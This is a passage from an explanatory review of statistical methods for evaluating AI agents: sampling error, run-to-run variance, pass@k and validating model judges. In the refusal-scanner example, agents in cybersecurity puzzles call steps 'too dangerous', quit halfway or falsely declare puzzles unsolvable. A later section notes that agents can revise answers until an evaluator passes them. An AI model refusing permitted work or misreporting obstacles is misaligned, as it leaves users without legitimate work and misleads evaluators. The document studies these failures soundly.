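Comparing many agents or subgroups creates a similar problem. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance that at least one has *p* < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher who knows the number of comparisons can correct for this. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals, raises each interval's confidence level so that the chance that they all contain their true values is at least about 95%. With *k* comparisons, each uses a significance level of 1 − 0.95^(1/*k*) instead of 0.05.

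In the MDCrow paper, Campbell and colleagues report that GPT-4o significantly outperformed the other GPT models, with *p*-values between 0.004 and 0.046. Correcting for comparisons between GPT-4o and all six other models lowers the significance threshold to 0.0085, so the result with *p* = 0.046 would no longer count as significant.

In an example from Arawjo, a student wants to choose the best of eight prompts for sorting customer messages. Arawjo ran all eight prompts on 120 messages and then repeatedly drew 20 of them at random. The prompt with the highest score in a draw was not the best one 43% of the time. With intervals corrected for the 28 pairwise comparisons, even the worst prompt could be ruled out in only 3% of the draws of 20 messages, compared with 97% of the draws of 80. A student who has to choose after only 20 messages can reasonably pick the top scorer, but the scores don't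 show that it is the best.

No correction works if the researcher doesn't disclose how many comparisons they tried. Small subgroups can also produce patterns that look meaningful. Campbell and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of subtasks in a prompt and noticed that two simpler systems "fluctuated erratically" on complex prompts. But the 25 prompts average only 2.5 per level across ten levels of complexity, so one success can move a point on the graph by up to 50 percentage points. Their test of the overall trend across all 25 prompts is much more informative than the individual points.

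### When a small study is enough

Researchers often defend a small evaluation as a demonstration of feasibility. Ferber and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept, and the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* likewise describes it as demonstrating "technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness".

This defence is sound for claims about what is possible. If an agent plans one complicated cancer treatment correctly, and the log shows that it did so without help or a shortcut, then such an agent can do it at least sometimes. Showing this doesn't require a random sample. The defence fails when the same paper uses its success rate to claim that the agent is reliable, because that claim covers all the cases the agent might meet.

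A small study can also establish a large effect. MDCrow's lead of 72% to 28% over the Python baseline was significant on the exact test even in the least favourable case. The oncology agent's lead over GPT-4 without tools, 87.2% to 30.3% of the expected statements, is also too large to attribute to chance. Even if the 109 statements counted as only 20 independent observations, one per patient, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

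But an effect too large to be luck can still come from an unfair comparison. The baseline needs the same information and a serious attempt to make it work, and the graders need to treat both systems alike. In the oncology study, GPT-4 without tools lacked some of the patients' data. The MDCrow comparison is fairer in this respect, because the Python baseline could run code and its instructions named suitable software packages. Both systems also used the same model, so the difference comes from MDCrow's tools and instructions. However, the result applies to GPT-4o in 2024, and a newer model might write the necessary code without special tools.

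A few dozen tasks are least useful for showing that something rarely happens. Campbell and colleagues recorded no hallucinations in their 25 runs with GPT-4o, but the Wilson interval for the hallucination rate is 0% to 13%. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 380 runs without a hallucination.

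## How often should each task be run?

An agent can pass a task and fail it on the next attempt, even with the same model, tools and instructions. A grader with limited time therefore has to choose between reading several runs of each task and reading one run each of more tasks. The better choice depends on whether the goal is to estimate an average success rate or to learn how dependable the agent is on a particular task.

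### Why the same agent passes and fails

One cause of variation between runs is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always picks the token with the highest score.

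An LLM's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Pham and colleagues used that setting for every model they tested in ChemGraph and found that performance varied between runs. They averaged results over three runs for only the two hardest of their 13 experiments.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and that the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Users can't control which other requests share their batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model outputs.

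An agent builds on whatever it has already written. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs, at temperature zero, of a coding agent asked to change part of Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "search for" and the other with "check". The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

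Tools can add further variation, since websites change and molecular simulations start from random velocities.

A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to get steadier results may also be testing a worse agent than the one people would use. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, a temperature of zero never reduced the spread between runs, and it lowered one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

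### Splitting the uncertainty in two

If an agent attempts each task once and passes 70% of them, it might always pass those tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have a 70% chance of passing each task. Distinguishing these cases takes repeated runs, such as Quntur's five per task, rather than single runs, such as MDCrow's. The difference matters to users because rerunning a failed task often works in the second case but never in the first.

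For *T* tasks run *R* times each, the variance of the average score is:

*V* = *B*/*T* + *W*/(*TR*)

*B* is the variance in the agent's chance of success between tasks. *W* is the variance in results between runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. The standard error is √*V*. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample and the runs are independent.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate. For a rate of 70%, the total is 0.21. Suppose *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.11:

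| Design | Logs to read | *B*/*T* | *W*/(*TR*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 20 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.10 |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0011 | 0.078 |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.046 |

Repeats reduce only the second term. Even with unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks, the standard error would stay above 0.071. New tasks reduce both terms, so a grader who has time to read 100 logs and wants to estimate an average should read one run of each of 100 tasks. Running 35 tasks once is about as informative as running 20 tasks five times, and requires about a third as much reading.

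*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for any *B* and *W*, as long as unused tasks remain. But it also reports a standard error that treats repeated runs of a task as independent. For 20 tasks run five times, this gives 0.046 instead of 0.078.

In the example, differences between tasks account for 48% of the total variance. Mustahsan and colleagues measured this share by running questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, 64 times each. The share ranged from 30% to 77%, depending on the model and the difficulty level. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found 27% to 31% for task completion. Repeats are more useful when the share is lower, but new tasks are still better. With a share of 30%, the standard error would be 0.068 for 20 tasks run five times each, compared with 0.046 for 100 tasks run once each.

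Miller also uses this split to argue against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. A model might answer one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the variance within questions but increases the variance between them. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples, which leaves the standard error for single runs unchanged and makes repeated runs useless.

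### When repeats are the better purchase

The rule counts only the time spent reading logs, but someone also has to write the tasks. If a task takes *t* hours to write and a run takes *g* hours to grade, the most efficient number of runs per task is about:

*R* = √((*W*/*B*) × (*t*/*g*))

If writing a task takes three hours and grading a run takes 20 minutes (both figures are invented), *t*/*g* is 9 and the formula gives about three runs per task. In 100 hours, the researchers could write 25 tasks and grade three runs of each, for a standard error of 0.074. With one run per task, they could write 30 tasks, but the standard error would be 0.084.

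Repeats are also worthwhile when the researchers care only about the tasks they have. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes an agent's average on a fixed set of tasks from its average over a wider population. If a laboratory wants an agent for exactly 20 routine analyses, the term *B*/*T* disappears, and running each analysis five times reduces the standard error from 0.074 to 0.033. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design with three runs per task, reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for its fixed set of tasks. The interval is narrow because it leaves out the variation between tasks, so it doesn't apply to other engineering problems.

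Comparing two agents on the same tasks is an intermediate case, because pairing their results removes much of the variation between tasks. Suppose both agents have the values of *B* and *W* used above, and their chances of success are correlated at 0.9 across tasks. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is 0.057 with 20 tasks run five times and 0.049 with 100 tasks run once. If writing 80 more tasks would be expensive, repeating the first 20 is the better choice.

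This explains why Bjarnason and colleagues call single runs unsound while Mustahsan and colleagues prefer more tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues studied comparisons on a fixed benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They ran the benchmark ten times in each of 12 set-ups, or 60,000 task runs in total, and the gap between a set-up's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, which matches the value calculated from *W* = 0.11 for 500 tasks. With that much noise, detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent.

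With 25 tasks, the same *W* gives a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Researchers who found 18 successes could easily find 16 or 20 if they ran the same tasks again.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, used even fewer tasks, with only four from astrophysics and genomics. They ran 432 configurations of an agent five times on each task, varying the model, the time limit and the instructions. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished some runs but not others. The time limits were only five to 20 minutes, so users who can wait longer may see fewer unfinished runs.

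Scores also varied between repeats. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between repeats explained 54% of the variance, and differences between configurations explained the other 46%. Averaging each score over five runs raises the configurations' share to about 81%, which fits the finding by Wiedmann and colleagues that reliable comparisons need about five runs.

A grader who wants both an average and some idea of consistency can repeat a few tasks. With 100 logs, one option is to run 70 tasks once and ten others, chosen at random, three times. If each task counts equally, the standard error is 0.050 instead of 0.046. The ten repeated tasks give a rough estimate of *W*, and comparing a passing and a failing log from the same task may show where the agent went wrong.

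### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who repeat tasks often report two measures besides the average success rate. For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. With *k* = 1, both equal the task's success rate.

If the agent succeeded in *c* of *R* runs, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*R* − *c*, *k*) / C(*R*, *k*)

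pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*R*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Researchers calculate the estimates for each task and then average them over the tasks. They need at least *k* runs per task.

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and *k* is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. Every choice includes at least one success, because only one run failed, so pass@3 is 1. Four of the ten choices leave out the failed run, so pass^3 is 0.4. Both figures are estimates from only five runs. If the agent's true chance of success were 80%, pass@3 would be 0.992 and pass^3 would be 0.512.

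In a laboratory, pass@k is useful when a chemist can easily recognise a good result. For example, the chemist might ask for a starting structure for a reaction, test each suggestion with a quick calculation and keep the first that works. But pass@k is misleading for a quantity nobody has measured. If three runs give three different acidities, one of them may be right, but the chemist may have no way to tell which.

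The ordinary success rate is the relevant figure for a clinician who puts a case to the agent once. pass^3 is the probability that three clinicians who ask about the same patient would all get correct advice. The probability of correct advice for all of three different patients, chosen at random, is the success rate cubed. This is usually lower than pass^3, because an agent that gets an easy case right once will probably get it right again.

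An agent can give the same wrong answer on every run, so a clinician who reruns it and gets the same answer can't assume that the answer is right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on clinical records, therefore reports how often all runs agree and separates agreement on the right verdict from agreement on a wrong one.

### How reliable agents have been

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-Bench's airline tasks, leaving out those the Amazon team had found faulty. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

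An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and these scores are then averaged over the tasks. An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models tested. Overall reliability, which also includes factors such as sensitivity to rewording, improved much less than accuracy over the period studied.

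Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs differ more. But an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is only informative alongside the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs: with five, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.20 on average, not zero.

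Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents still fail far too often on realistic tasks to be considered perfectly consistent, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is their reply to the objection that reliability needs no separate attention because it will improve as agents do.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each and found large differences of this kind.

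| Model | Success rate (pass@1) | All 20 runs succeed (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus led Kimi by nine points on the success rate but by 30 points on pass^20. If Opus had had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Its actual pass^20 was much higher, so it must pass nearly half the tasks almost every time, and most of its failures must be on the rest. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, so it could be useful to someone who can reliably pick out the successful run. A language model played the customer in these tasks, so some of the variation may come from the customer rather than the agent.

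The closest evidence for specialised science comes from *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026), which tested another quantum chemistry agent on six university-level exercises, each at two difficulty levels. The agent attempted all 12 versions ten times with each of eight models, the newest from December 2025. A run succeeded only if a program that checked the numbers gave it full marks and a model judge gave it more than 90%.

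With GPT-5, the agent averaged about 99% from both graders, but its success rate was 82%. Its pass@3 was 0.99 and its pass^3 was 0.54, so at least one of three attempts would almost always fully succeed, but all three would do so only about half the time. The strict pass mark explains much of the low pass^3, which rose to 0.83 when Bai and colleagues accepted 90% from both graders.

The published figures match a calculation that pools all 120 runs, 98 of them successful, instead of averaging pass^3 across versions. Pooling ignores whether the failures fell on the same versions. If the 22 failures were spread evenly over the 12 versions, pass^3 would be about 0.51 and pass@3 would be 1. If they were concentrated in as few versions as possible, pass^3 would be 0.79 and pass@3 would be 0.83, because the agent would never have solved two of the versions.

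Failures did concentrate for at least one other model. GPT-4.1 often built the wrong type of ring molecule in the harder version of one exercise, so a chemist who kept rerunning that exercise would often have seen the same mistake. Publishing the number of successes for each version would let readers calculate both measures correctly.

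## Can a model judge or a fixed check replace the human reader?

A model judge or a fixed program can take over most of the reading, but specialists first have to decide what counts as success and compare the automatic verdicts with their own on a sample of logs. In published tests, model judges have decided whether a run succeeded about as consistently as a second person would, but they have been much worse at finding the step where a run went wrong.

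### Building a judge in seven steps

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps and illustrate each with the same example, a search for refusals in the logs of agents attempting cybersecurity puzzles. They call any tool that searches logs automatically a "scanner", whether it is a fixed program or a model judge.

| Step | What the researchers did in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | They wanted to know whether unexpectedly low scores reflected the models' real ability. |
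| 2. Organise the logs | They removed incomplete runs and collected 1,247 logs from four models. |
| 3. Read some logs | They found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. |
| 4. Narrow the question | They asked whether refusals were causing the failures. |
| 5. Build the scanner | They wrote a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. |
| 6. Validate it | A researcher labelled 400 logs by hand and compared the labels with the judge's. |
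| 7. Use the results | They counted refusals for each model, and could then rerun the affected puzzles. |

The researchers first tried a fixed program that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models word refusals in many ways. The researchers then replaced it with a model judge. The judge sometimes carried on with the puzzle instead of grading the log, so they had to explain its job more clearly in the prompt.

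The finished judge had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals. F1 combines the share of flagged logs that contain a refusal with the share of refusals that the judge flags, and 1 is perfect. The judge also chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. However, refusals are easy to recognise, and only one person labelled them. The paper also names GPT-5 as the judge but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model was used.

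After seeing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up by claiming that a puzzle was unsolvable. They added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the judge on the same 400 logs. This is a sensible way to improve a rubric, but it meant the logs were no longer an independent test. It is safer to split the labelled logs in two, revise the rubric using one half, and leave the other untouched until the judge is final.

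According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, one person is enough to label logs for an objective question, such as whether the agent wrote valid code, but a subjective question may need several. Most judgements about scientific method are subjective. Dubois and colleagues also advise researchers to label some logs that the judge did not flag, to find out what it misses. They suggest asking the judge to explain its verdict before giving it and to cite the relevant lines, which makes its mistakes easier to spot. Researchers who change the judge's model need to validate the judge again.

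### How often judges match people

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as finding the bank charge for a restaurant order. GPT-5.4 Mini judged each run from the agent's actions, the screenshots and the final answer. Four people then graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and fewer by each of two other agents.

In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) asked their judge, GPT-4.1, narrower questions. They split each task into subgoals, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and had the judge assess one subgoal at a time. They ran the judge several times and took the majority verdict.

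| Source and agent | What the judge decided | Sample | Kappa against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 | Task success | 128 runs | 0.77 |
| Jang and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 | Single rubric criteria | 1,094 criteria | 0.69 |
| Jang and colleagues: GPT-5.4 Mini | Task success | 32 runs | 0.60 |
| Jang and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash | Task success | 32 runs | 0.49 |
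| Chong and colleagues: GPT-5 | Subgoals, airline tasks | 42 subgoals | 0.84 |
| Chong and colleagues: GPT-5 | Subgoals, everyday assistant tasks | 31 subgoals | 0.92 |
| Chong and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | Subgoals, airline tasks | 37 subgoals | 0.71 |
| Chong and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | Subgoals, everyday assistant tasks | 40 subgoals | 0.60 |

The kappa of 0.77 is close to the highest reported earlier between people for pass-or-fail verdicts on agent runs. The judge disagreed with people on 14 of the 128 runs, passing six that they had failed and failing eight that they had passed.

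The highest kappa in the table, 0.92, is less impressive than it looks. It reflects a single disagreement across 31 subgoals, and a second would lower it to about 0.84. Chong and colleagues also counted every subgoal that people labelled "ambiguous" as agreement with the judge. Each group of subgoals came from only nine or ten test cases.

A judge can also be good on one agent's logs and mediocre on another's. Jang and colleagues suggest that the lower kappas for the other two agents partly reflect the small samples and less practised grading. That may be true, but a researcher who had validated the judge only on Claude's runs would not have known that agreement was lower for the other agents.

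The judge's accuracy also depended on the type of criterion. It made no errors on 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but it was wrong on 15% of the criteria about what the agent had reported, such as whether it had summarised something correctly. Many of the criteria for scientific logs are about what the agent reported.

A larger model isn't always a better judge. When Jang and colleagues gave the same 128 runs to five other models, the full-size GPT-5.4 did worst, with a kappa of 0.51. It wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed only one. Showing the judge one step of a run at a time also made it worse. A criterion counted as met if any single screenshot seemed to satisfy it, so this version wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole run.

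*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects errors in written laboratory procedures and turns them into instructions for machines and people. Two model judges scored the corrections and the resulting code. Eight biologists then checked a 30% sample, with two of them scoring each response independently. They didn't know which model had produced the response or how the judges had scored it.

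The experts' average scores differed from the judges' by between −1.6 and +1.8 points out of 100, which suggests that the judges were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But averages can match even when individual scores don't. If the experts gave half the corrections full marks and the other half zero, and the judges did the reverse, both averages would be 50.

### Locating the faulty step

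To fix an agent, a developer needs to know where it went wrong, which is harder to determine. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), specialists in software and debugging marked every error they found in 148 logs of web research and programming tasks, 841 in total, or nearly six per log. Eight models then had to find the errors and sort them into categories, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading a tool's output.

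The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and category of 18% of the errors in the research logs and 5% in the programming logs. Counting location alone, it got 55% and 24% right. The programming logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current judges can do.

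A judge can be bad at locating errors and still give useful overall scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got both the location and category right for only 5% of the errors in the research logs, but its overall scores for those logs correlated with the human scores at 0.74. Researchers therefore have to validate a judge on the kind of verdict they plan to use, because good agreement on overall quality doesn't justify trusting its explanation of a failure.

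Model judges seem to do better when the question is narrower. Chong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe what had gone wrong with particular subgoals, and people disagreed with 6% to 23% of its descriptions, depending on the agent and the tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable with the TRAIL scores, because the subgoals already specified what to look for.

### Searching logs for faulty tests

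Model judges can also look for faults in the test itself, such as the broken tools and leaked answers described earlier. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built judges for four kinds of flaw:

- the agent can get at the answer without doing the task;
- a tool or the software environment doesn't work;
- the agent can pass by guessing;
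- the instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take.

Five people graded 770 logs while the model judges were in development. The researchers then stopped changing the judges and tested them on other logs, 742 of which people graded. The judges found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that the reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. They missed other flaws, and their performance varied a good deal with the benchmark, the flaw and the model.

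The people who graded the 742 test logs could see the judges' output. This helps reviewers find flaws they would have overlooked, but it makes their grades less reliable for measuring how good the judges are. Graders often change their minds after seeing an automatic verdict, as the web graders did in the study by Rosset and colleagues. Graders could avoid this by recording their own verdict before looking at the judge's output.

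Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many logs it takes to rule out a common flaw. If a share *r* of the logs contains the flaw and the reader catches a share *s* of those, the probability of finding nothing in *n* logs is:

(1 − *rs*)ⁿ

If 5% of logs are flawed, and a person catches 80% of those while a model judge catches 50%, then a person who reads 75 logs has about a 5% chance of finding nothing, and so does a judge that reads 120. The judge can therefore make up for its misses by reading more, and running a model on more logs costs little. But this calculation assumes that a reader is equally likely to catch every flawed log. If the judge can't recognise a particular flaw at all, reading more logs won't help it find that flaw.

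### Programs for the numbers, a judge for the rest

The El Agente group, which graded Quntur by hand, has since moved to automatic grading. A number-checking program and a model judge let Bai and colleagues grade 960 runs for El Agente Gráfico, compared with 170 for Quntur and Claude Code together. If grading a run by hand took 20 minutes (an invented figure), 960 runs would take 320 hours.

The program also corrects a weakness of the Quntur rubric, which gave high marks to badly wrong acidity values. A program that compared those values with experimental ones would have failed them all, but one that compared them with a reference calculation using the same crude approximation might have passed them. A chemist has to decide which comparison is appropriate and how large a difference to accept.

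Automatic grading loses the human ability to deal with the unexpected. Quntur's graders could ignore a misplaced criterion and decide how serious each error was. A model judge might do the same, but only if the rubric allows it and the model can assess the chemistry correctly. Fixed pass marks can also change the results a lot, as they did for El Agente Gráfico.

The group's later system, which writes its own software tools for quantum simulations, uses automatic evaluation inside the agent as well. In *El Agente Forjador*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using the system on 24 tasks with five coding-agent set-ups, which could mean 360 combinations, not counting repeat runs. After each attempt, an evaluator, itself a coding agent, checks that the scripts ran without bugs, that the simulation was adequate and that the results are complete. If it finds the attempt inadequate,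 it writes a plan for another.

Having an agent revise its answer until an evaluator passes it is a good way to improve the agent's work, but it creates a risk for grading. If the final judge applies the same criteria as the evaluator, the agent has in effect revised its answer until it passed the final judge too. The errors most likely to remain are those the evaluator can't recognise. Researchers who use such a loop should validate the final judge on answers the loop has produced.

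### Correcting a judge with a few expert verdicts

Researchers can use a judge that makes mistakes if experts also grade a random sample of the same runs. The corrected success rate is:

*T* = *H* + (*J*₂ − *J*₁)

*H* is the experts' success rate on the sample, *J*₁ is the judge's success rate on the same sample, and *J*₂ is the judge's rate on all the runs. Statisticians call the estimate that combines these rates a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers use a version of it called "prediction-powered inference".

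Suppose a judge passes 240 of 400 runs, or 60%, and experts grade 40 of the 400:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: success | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| Experts: failure | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The experts passed 55% of the sample. The judge passed 65% of the sample and 60% of the full set, so the corrected rate is 55% + (60% − 65%) = 50%. This corrects for the judge's ten-point overestimate on the sample. It also allows for the sample containing slightly more successes than the full set, as the judge's higher pass rate on the sample suggests.

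The standard error depends on how often the experts and the judge disagree:

√[(*V*/*n*) × (1 − *n*/*N*)]

*V* is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts on a run, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, while *n* is the number of runs the experts graded and *N* is the total. Here *V* is 0.144 and the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. With the 40 expert verdicts alone, it would be 7.6 points. To reach 5.7 without the judge, the experts would have to grade about 66 runs, which would take nearly nine more hours at 20 minutes each. (These figures describe uncertainty about the 400 runs themselves. Uncertainty about other tasks comes on top.)

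This method avoids the division that makes the earlier correction formula unstable, but it can still fail in several ways.

**The judge is too weak.** In one part of *MM-ToolSandBox*, a person passed 90 of 100 runs, and a judge disagreed with 23 of the person's verdicts. The variance of the difference between their verdicts is at least 0.177, while the variance of the person's verdicts is 0.09. Using that judge to correct a small sample would therefore take about twice as many human verdicts as ignoring it, for the same precision. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying the bracket in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1 that is near 0 when the judge adds little.

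Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately including borderline cases and rare categories in a validation set. This helps find a judge's weaknesses, but because the sample isn't random, it exaggerates how often the judge errs. Researchers then have to calculate the correction separately for each group of runs and weight it by the group's share of all runs. If experts check only the runs that the judge failed, they won't find any that it wrongly passed.

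**A correction for a judge's bias on one agent may not suit another.** On the iPhone tasks, the success rate based on the judge's verdicts was lower than the rate based on people's verdicts by 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 6.3 points for each of the other two agents. Each gap is a net difference of only two runs, so the true biases could be similar or further apart. Researchers comparing agents need expert verdicts on each agent's runs.

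**The important errors are rare.** If the judge wrongly passes 2% of all runs, a random sample of 40 runs has a 45% chance of containing none of these errors. The researchers would then calculate a correction of zero and see no sign in the sample that it was wrong. This matters most when the few false passes are dangerous, as in medicine.

The correction also treats the experts' verdicts as the truth. It can't remove a mistake that the experts make too.

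### Do judges share the agent's blind spots?

One objection to model judges is that they may have the same gaps in knowledge as the agents they grade. A model that would leave a necessary reference compound out of its own calculations may also miss that omission in another agent's log.

The study by Chong and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Agreement with people was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an agent built on GPT-4.1, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the other three agents. The evidence is weak because each kappa comes from at most about 40 subgoals, and Chong and colleagues don't report whether the judge was too lenient with its own model.

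Jang and colleagues tested whether their OpenAI judge favoured OpenAI's agents and found no evidence that it did. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash regrade 511 runs by the two OpenAI agents, and it passed slightly more of them than the OpenAI judge did in every comparison, by 0.8 to 7.1 points. Gemini wasn't simply more lenient, because it passed fewer of the Claude runs than the OpenAI judge did.

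But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Leaving out the overly strict GPT-5.4, the judges that Jang and colleagues compared agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.90 and with people at only 0.67 to 0.79. A majority vote among these judges would therefore keep many of their errors. (Some of the errors could also be the people's.)

Adding more judges is especially unhelpful when the log itself is misleading, as with the archive search results that fooled all three of Jeffries's models. Chong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their judge. It reads only the log, so it can't tell whether a database really changed, but a fixed program can open the database and check. Giving the judge information that the agent lacked, such as a reference solution or the final state of the files, will probably help more than switching to another company's model.

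Human readers have problems too. Annotators for TRAIL needed 30 to 40 minutes per log, at a cost of $12.66 each, so marking all 148 logs took between 74 and 99 hours. People are also inconsistent, and they probably become less attentive after hours of reading. A model judge that repeats a mistake on every log can do more damage than one careless human grader, but a repeated mistake is also easier to measure and correct.

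A model judge is hardly worth using for a few dozen runs, because validating it properly would take at least as long as reading the logs. It becomes worthwhile with hundreds of runs, or when the researchers will apply the same rubric to new agents for years.

### What still needs a domain expert

Experts are hardest to replace before grading starts, when someone has to decide which approximations are acceptable, how accurate an answer must be, and whether a wrong setting should fail a run or only lower its score. These decisions depend on what the result is for. A model can draft the rubric and the reference answers, but a specialist should approve both. The faulty slope maps in the geographic tasks showed why reference answers need this check.

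Experts also have to label the sample used to validate the judge, ideally without seeing its verdicts. If another model labels the sample, the researchers learn only whether the two models agree.

After that, programs can check file formats, settings and numbers, and a validated model judge can look for refusals, missing steps and claims that don't match the tool results. Experts can spend their remaining time on runs where the program and the judge give different verdicts, a random sample of runs that passed, and any result that would change what a chemist or doctor does next.
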